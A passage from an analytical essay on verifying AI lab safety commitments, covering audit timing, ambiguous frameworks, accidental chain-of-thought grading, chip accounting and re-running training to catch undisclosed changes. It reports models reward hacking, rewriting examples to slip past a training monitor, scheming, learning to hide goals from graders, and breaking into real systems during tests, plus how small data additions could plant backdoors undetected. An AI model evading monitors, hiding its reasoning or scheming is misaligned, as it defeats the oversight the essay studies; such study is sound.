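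Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They recommend combining periodic audits of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automatic reviews after each new release or serious incident.

Checking for skipped tests at each release takes little more inspection time than an annual audit. The 144 hours come to 12 hours per release, so one inspector could check all 8 tests in a day and a half. The lab would have to finish testing at least two working days before the release and wait for the inspector's answer. Including the repeated tests and stronger retests, each release takes about 1.6 person-weeks of inspection, which two inspectors can do in under a week. The state laws let labs publish the report as late as release day, so outsiders may have no time to read it before the public starts using the model.

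An annual audit can still deter a lab from skipping tests, because the gap in its records remains for auditors to find. Whether it does depends on the penalty. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Suppose a lab gains $9 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early, and the fine is its only cost. By the deterrence condition given earlier, inspectors would have to catch more than 90 percent of such violations. A complete check of honest logs could achieve that. If the gain were $100 million, they would have to catch more than 99 percent, which any inspection would struggle to guarantee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its earlier engrossed version, allowed fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Bad publicity adds to the penalty, but nobody has measured by how much.

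### When nobody agrees what the policy requires

All these calculations assume that the inspector knows which tests the policy requires. Suppose the example lab's policy required 8 tests for every "significant update" instead of every release, and the lab made 20 smaller updates as well as its 12 releases. The number of required tests could be anything from 96 to 256, depending on how many of the smaller updates count as significant. An inspector could spend 9.6 person-weeks tracing all 256 and find that only the 96 tests for the releases ran, but still not know whether the lab had skipped 160 required tests or none.

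OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and that it was activating the associated safeguards. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the company had omitted safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, which its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and thought the wording was clear.

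OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. An inspector inside the company could have examined those tests and perhaps found them too weak. But no amount of time there would have shown whether the safeguards were required if the model lacked that autonomy. Somebody with authority has to decide that, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to do so before a release. California's attorney general would not confirm whether there was an investigation.

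The laws allow some of this vagueness. All three states require a new report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, and let the developer describe in its own framework how it decides what counts. Their bans on misleading statements also exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company accused of misleading the public therefore has a better defence if its framework is ambiguous than if it is precise.

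A company can also choose to promise less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did so by publishing a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its more detailed safety policy outside the law's scope. An auditor would probably find that the company had followed the less detailed document, because it contains so few commitments. Precise promises are easier to audit, but they also give staff a stronger reason to choose a weak test. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that strict thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result.

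The opposing argument is that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical rules, so companies need room to revise their own. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the level of detail in these frameworks as a choice California still has to make in implementing its law. A lab could keep that flexibility and still give inspectors something to check by sending them, before testing begins on each model, a dated list of the tests it considers necessary and a reason for each test it left out. The inspectors could then challenge an omission while there was still time to run the test.

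## Undisclosed training changes: records, recomputation and comparison of models

A lab can run every required test and still give an inspector a false account of how it trained the model. For instance, engineers at the example lab add a reward for speed but don't update their description of the training. To find such a change, the inspector can read the lab's records, account for its chips, repeat parts of the training, or compare the released model with the tested one. Some of these checks take a few hours, while others need a large fraction of the computing power used for the original run.

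### What each change leaves behind

| Change | Example | Main traces | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reward or dataset | A new bonus for speed | Code history; stored training examples and their scores; checkpoints from before and after | Code history often for years; examples and checkpoints until staff delete them |
| Extra round of fine-tuning | One more day of training on new examples | A short job in the cluster's log; a new fingerprint of the weights | The log until staff delete it; the fingerprint as long as the weights exist |
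| Unreported run | A separate model trained on 2 percent of the chips | Chip time; the new model's weights | Chip time until staff delete the logs; the weights until staff delete them |
| Model changed after its tests | Staff test one checkpoint and release a later one | Two different fingerprints; different answers to the same prompts | As long as somebody keeps the tested version, its fingerprint or its answers |

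How long a trace lasts depends partly on how much storage it needs. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, checkpoints for all 10,000 segments of the example lab's main run would fill 50,000 terabytes, so engineers have a legitimate reason to delete most of them. Code history takes up very little space, so an inspector who arrives late will often find the code history but not the checkpoints needed to verify that the training followed it.

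### Errors that labs found late

The best-documented undisclosed changes are accidents. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They try not to reward or penalise its contents, because doing so may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning without behaving any better.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to this reasoning in about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a training task) for its Mythos Preview model. The error affected computer-use tasks, office work and some science problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to its safety report on Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still not training on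 the chain of thought.

OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, models that graded answers during training could also read the reasoning behind them. This affected 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error by building an automatic detector and running it on the records of past training runs.

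The table combines these disclosures with release dates from Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*.

| First affected model | Released | Share of training affected | Time from release to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (smaller, separate error) | 5 February 2026 | Less than 0.01 percent | None; the release documents reported it |
| Opus 4.6 (error shared with Mythos Preview) | 5 February 2026 | About 8 percent for Mythos Preview | About two months |
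| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 1.5 percent | About a month or more |

These intervals only approximate how long the errors went unnoticed, because the errors began during training, before the release dates, and the labs may have found them some time before publishing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a 2025 case with a different cause. Opus 4's reasoning was also open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid that. A later risk report cleared up the confusion.

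Nobody could have tipped off an inspector about the technical errors before the labs noticed them. According to Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, OpenAI adopted a framework in September 2026 for reporting misbehaviour by its models sooner, even before it has explained or fixed the problem. Faster reporting shortens the time between finding a problem and disclosing it, but not the time it takes to find one.

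### Reading change records and code

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates that reading 100 random samples of the reward code's input would probably have caught the 8 percent error. The arithmetic behind the rule of three supports this estimate. The table shows the results for all three errors, assuming each sample takes five minutes to read.

| Share of samples affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples for a 95 percent chance | Reading time |
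|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | Almost 100 percent | 36 | 3 hours |
| 1.5 percent | 78 percent | 199 | 17 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | About 30,000 | 62 person-weeks |

A single morning's reading could therefore have uncovered an error that affected three Anthropic models. Redwood estimates that it would take a few person-hours to notice the error, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would catch such errors before training starts. Redwood suspects, though it calls this speculation, that many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. An inspector who doesn't know that the reward code shouldn't see the model's reasoning won't recognize the error, however many samples they read. Before opening any files, the inspector should ask the lab for a list of the things it says it never trains on.

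Detecting the smallest error requires a different method. Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in a stored attempt and checking whether the reward changes. If the reward code doesn't have access to the reasoning, the reward should stay the same apart from random variation. An inspector could run this test on every training task's reward code, which would make rarely used tasks no harder to check than common ones. Redwood also suggests reading more samples from influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smallest error was concentrated.

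Checking the 400 training changes for the year takes longer, because the inspector has to compare each record with the code and logs. With five false records and a recognition rate of 0.6, the earlier sample of 181 records, at two hours each, had a detection probability of 79 percent. An inspector who spent one hour on each could read 362 records in the same time. If working faster lowered the recognition rate to 0.4, the detection probability would still rise to 89 percent, but at a rate of 0.2 it would fall to 63 percent. Reading twice as fast helps only if the inspector remains more than half as likely as before to recognise each false record.

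Software can do much of the reading. Anthropic tested a main component of the system that monitors its training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. For about 90 percent of the examples, the monitor caught the problem often enough to rate it as severe. Anthropic then took examples that the monitor caught reliably and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to avoid detection. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40 percent were no longer rated as severe.

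This is a rare measurement of something close to a recognition rate for training data. But it concerns misbehaviour by a model, and an engineer's false description of a change may be easier or harder to spot. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor. That test may be the more relevant of the two for a lab that is trying to deceive an inspector.

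### Accounting for chips

An unreported training run may leave no change record, but it still needs chips. If the example lab has 100,000 chips, they provide 36.5 million chip-days a year. The inspector subtracts the chip-days used for declared training, customers' use, experiments and repairs from this total to find any that are unaccounted for. With a complete job log and an independent count of the chips, this might take one person a week or two and would need almost no computing power.

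Subtraction can detect a run only if it is larger than the lab's usual unexplained remainder, so it would miss the 2 percent run hidden in a 5 percent gap in the earlier example.

Shavit proposes inspecting a random sample of chips. Software built into each chip would interrupt the chip at random moments to record a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. An inspector would later read the fingerprints and ask the lab for the training records behind them. If a fingerprint matched none of the training runs the lab had declared, the inspector would know that the lab had left one out.

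Suppose an undeclared run uses a share u of the lab's chips throughout the year. Each chip records f fingerprints a day on average, and an inspection covers the last m days. The chance that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is

u × (1 − e^(−fm))

The term in brackets is the chance that the chip recorded at least one fingerprint in those m days. To find the run with probability p, the inspector has to check s chips over the year:

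s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − u(1 − e^(−fm)))

With Shavit's values of one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, the term in brackets is 0.95. A run on 2 percent of the chips therefore shows up on 1.9 percent of inspected chips, and the inspector needs to check 120 chips for a 90 percent chance of finding it. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the inspection would take about 6 person-weeks.

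Smaller runs are much harder to find. Detecting a run that uses 0.1 percent of the lab's chip time requires checking about 2,400 chips, which takes roughly 126 person-weeks. At the example lab, 0.1 percent is 36,500 chip-days, slightly more than Google's 2022 model PaLM would have needed on Nvidia's H100 chips, by Shavit's calculation. An extra day of fine-tuning could use far less, and Shavit says the system isn't meant for small-scale training.

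The proposal also needs hardware and institutions that didn't exist when Shavit wrote. The chips would have to refuse to run without the recording software, and someone would have to keep a register of chip owners so that a lab couldn't use undeclared chips. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. The software can't easily tell model training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first. A lab could use those exempt chips for an unreported training run.

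### Re-running parts of the training

If the lab has kept its checkpoints, an inspector can test whether the declared training produced the model. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data the lab says came next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines this method with several tests that need less computation.

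Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector repeats a random sample of segments. The earlier sample-size formula gives the following numbers for the example lab's 10,000 segments.

| Altered segments | Segments to re-run for 95 percent detection | Share of the original computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95 percent |
| 20 | About 1,391 | 14 percent |
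| 200 | About 149 | 1.5 percent |

If the original run occupied the lab's cluster for 60 days, re-running 1,391 segments would take the whole cluster a little over 8 days, or a tenth of the cluster 83 days. Segments can run in parallel because each starts from its own stored checkpoint. If a person spent half a day on every segment, the review would take 139 person-weeks. If software made the comparisons, the inspector would need to examine only the mismatches.

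The figures depend on three assumptions, none of which is quite true: that recomputing an unaltered segment reproduces its result exactly, that nobody can tamper with the stored checkpoints and data, and that an altered segment always gives a visibly different result.

Small variations in the hardware produce slightly different weights even when training is repeated faithfully. The inspector must therefore allow some difference, but allowing too much will hide real alterations. If 1 percent of unaltered segments exceed the allowed difference, re-running 1,391 segments produces about 14 false alarms, which take nearly 6 person-weeks to clear at two working days each. If only 60 percent of altered segments exceed it, the inspector has to re-run about 2,319 segments to keep the 95 percent detection probability, which takes 23 percent of the original computing power.

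A dishonest lab could also invent a training history that leads to the right final weights. Choi and colleagues make this harder by tying the order of the training data and the model's random starting weights to a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one item afterwards changes the fingerprint, so the declared data no longer matches the order in which the model learned it.

The tests that need less computing power rely on a model fitting data best just after training on it. The inspector takes 1 percent of the data from each segment and checks whether the model's fit to that sample improves at the right checkpoint. Applied to the whole run, these tests use about 1.3 percent of the original computing power. They can reveal that a lab skipped data it claimed to have used, or joined the beginning of one run to the end of another.

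Tests that need the training data can't reveal undisclosed additions, because the inspector doesn't have that data. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one of the 18 segments of a training run. Adding 5 percent more data in the form of computer code, or 50 percent more of the original kind of web text, made the weights move noticeably further than in other segments. Re-running the segment then confirmed the change. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of data, added to only a few segments, would escape detection. That could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

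The experiment used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. A bigger limitation is that the full protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples during training, so the lab can't commit to the data in advance. The example lab's engineers added their reward for speed at this stage, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their errors at the same stage. An inspector could still recalculate the rewards for stored answers, which would catch an honest mistake but not a lab that had rewritten the answers and scores together.

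Re-running also requires more access than any of the other checks, since the inspector needs the data, code and weights. Shavit suggests using a separate group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The lab would load this material onto the chips, and the inspector would see only whether the results matched.

### Comparing the tested and released models

An inspector with access to both sets of weights can compare their fingerprints in minutes to find out whether a lab changed a model after its tests. Outsiders can only compare the two versions' answers, so they need ordinary access to the released version and either answers from the tested version or continuing access to it.

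Suppose the tested model shows some behaviour in a share p₁ of its answers and the released model shows it in a share p₂. For a 95 percent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the inspector needs roughly this many answers from each model:

n = 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, n is about 715, and if it falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, n is about 7,700. Software can collect that many answers in a day, so it takes little computing. But an inspector who compares 20 behaviours at this standard should expect about one false alarm even if the lab changed nothing. A real difference may also come from a new safety filter or new instructions to the model, with no change to the weights.

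The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of answers. With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and the released version for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one when the prompt gave the model no particular goal. There was no significant difference when the prompt strongly pushed the model towards a goal, so an inspector who had used only that kind of prompt would have missed the change.

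Testing an unfinished version of a model is common and often disclosed. Apollo Research lists its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex as using near-final checkpoints. The inspector needs to know whether the changes made after testing matter.

Even the lab can find it hard to establish whether a training error affected a model. After finding its grading error, OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the error made no difference to a score for how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer thought that OpenAI's evidence as a whole removed about 80 percent of the extra concern raised by the error. The remaining concern was about rare statements. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down each time, the model could have learned to stop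 mentioning the goal without any visible effect on the score. Such statements would have appeared in only 1.5 of every 100,000 training attempts, so someone would have had to read about 200,000 random attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

### Keeping records and being present

Suppose engineers at the example lab change a reward for two weeks and then change it back. An inspector who visits once a year can find this only if the visit overlaps with the change or with the time the lab keeps records of it. If the change is equally likely to start at any time of year, the chance of an overlap is

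(2 + weeks of record-keeping + weeks of visit) / 52

up to a maximum of 1.

| Records kept after the change ends | 4-week visit | 8-week visit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12 percent | 19 percent |
| 4 weeks | 19 percent | 27 percent |
| 13 weeks | 37 percent | 44 percent |
| 26 weeks | 62 percent | 69 percent |
| 52 weeks | 100 percent | 100 percent |

These are upper limits on the detection probability, since the inspector must still examine the right record and recognise the fault. Doubling the visit from four weeks to eight raises the limit by about 8 percentage points. Keeping records for 26 weeks instead of 13 raises it by 25 points and takes no extra inspection time. If the lab keeps no records, an inspector has to be present during those two weeks, which is the strongest argument for embedded evaluators. If it keeps all records for a year in a form that staff can't edit, an inspector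 who visits once a year is as likely to see the evidence as an embedded evaluator, although by then nobody may remember the reason for the change.

An Anthropic investigation shows that searching old records again can reveal incidents missed the first time. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff collecting records for METR found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found nothing else as serious. The incidents came from tests, but the same case for keeping records applies to training changes. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months,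 the January incident would probably have stayed hidden no matter how many people METR sent.

Records are less useful if the lab edits them. An inspector can detect later edits by collecting a fingerprint of each log and checkpoint as the lab creates it, because an edited file would no longer match its fingerprint. The fingerprints take up almost no space and reveal nothing about the contents.

### Assessing a training run while it happens

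Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders routinely examine the later stages of training. Apollo's main reason is that a model might show signs of scheming midway through training and then learn to hide them. A test of the final checkpoint would find nothing, but earlier checkpoints would still contain the evidence. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

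The proposal covers three kinds of work, which expose different amounts of the lab's secrets:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test intermediate versions of the model. The lab can run a fixed set of tests for them, or give them direct access so that they can follow up on odd results.
- In data inspections, they examine the training examples, the tasks and rewards, and the model's attempts at those tasks.
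- In process reviews, the lab records each decision to change the training, together with the observation that prompted it, and shares the log.

A process review comes closest to a search for undisclosed changes. It also addresses a problem that reading the training data would miss. Staff may add data to correct bad behaviour each time they see it, and each correction may be reasonable. But after enough rounds, the lab has in effect selected a model whose misbehaviour its own checks can't detect. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is too much.

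Data inspections are the hardest to arrange. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a sentence, such as the design of an algorithm. A lab can protect the first kind by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting what leaves them. Once an evaluator has learned a secret of the second kind, only a confidentiality agreement protects it. Apollo therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply. The second option suits an inspector with limited time because the change in behaviour shows where to look. If one such gap covers 50 of the example lab's 10,000 segments, re-running all 50 takes 0.5 percent of the original computing power.

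Apollo expects the work not to delay releases, because it can be done during training. Apollo does not estimate how many person-weeks the work would take, and it has an interest in the proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. METR's planned study of a large OpenAI training run will be an early test of the idea.

### What works on the largest models

Labs have already used several of these checks on their most advanced models. OpenAI's scan of past runs and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts show that software can go through very large sets of records. Comparing fingerprints and answers is no harder for a large model than for a small one. All of these checks depend on the lab being honest about which records and models exist.

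Methods that require less trust in the lab have been tested much less. Choi and colleagues ran training experiments on GPT-2 and checked some of the results on published models with up to a billion weights. Shavit's chip inspections are a design with unsolved problems.

A cryptographic proof would be stronger than either. The lab would publish a certificate showing that a given result came from a stated computation, such as training on a particular dataset or answering with a particular set of weights. An inspector could check the certificate without repeating the work or seeing the data. In 2023 Choi and colleagues called such methods impractically slow for training, and Shavit judged that neither proofs of a model's answers nor secure joint training could yet scale to the most advanced models. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still treated verification strong enough to catch small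 hidden runs as a future goal.

Labs can already publish fingerprints of the full record of each large training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints, as Shavit suggests. A lab that published them in April could not replace those records undetected before an inspector arrived in October, though the fingerprints wouldn't show that it had declared every run.
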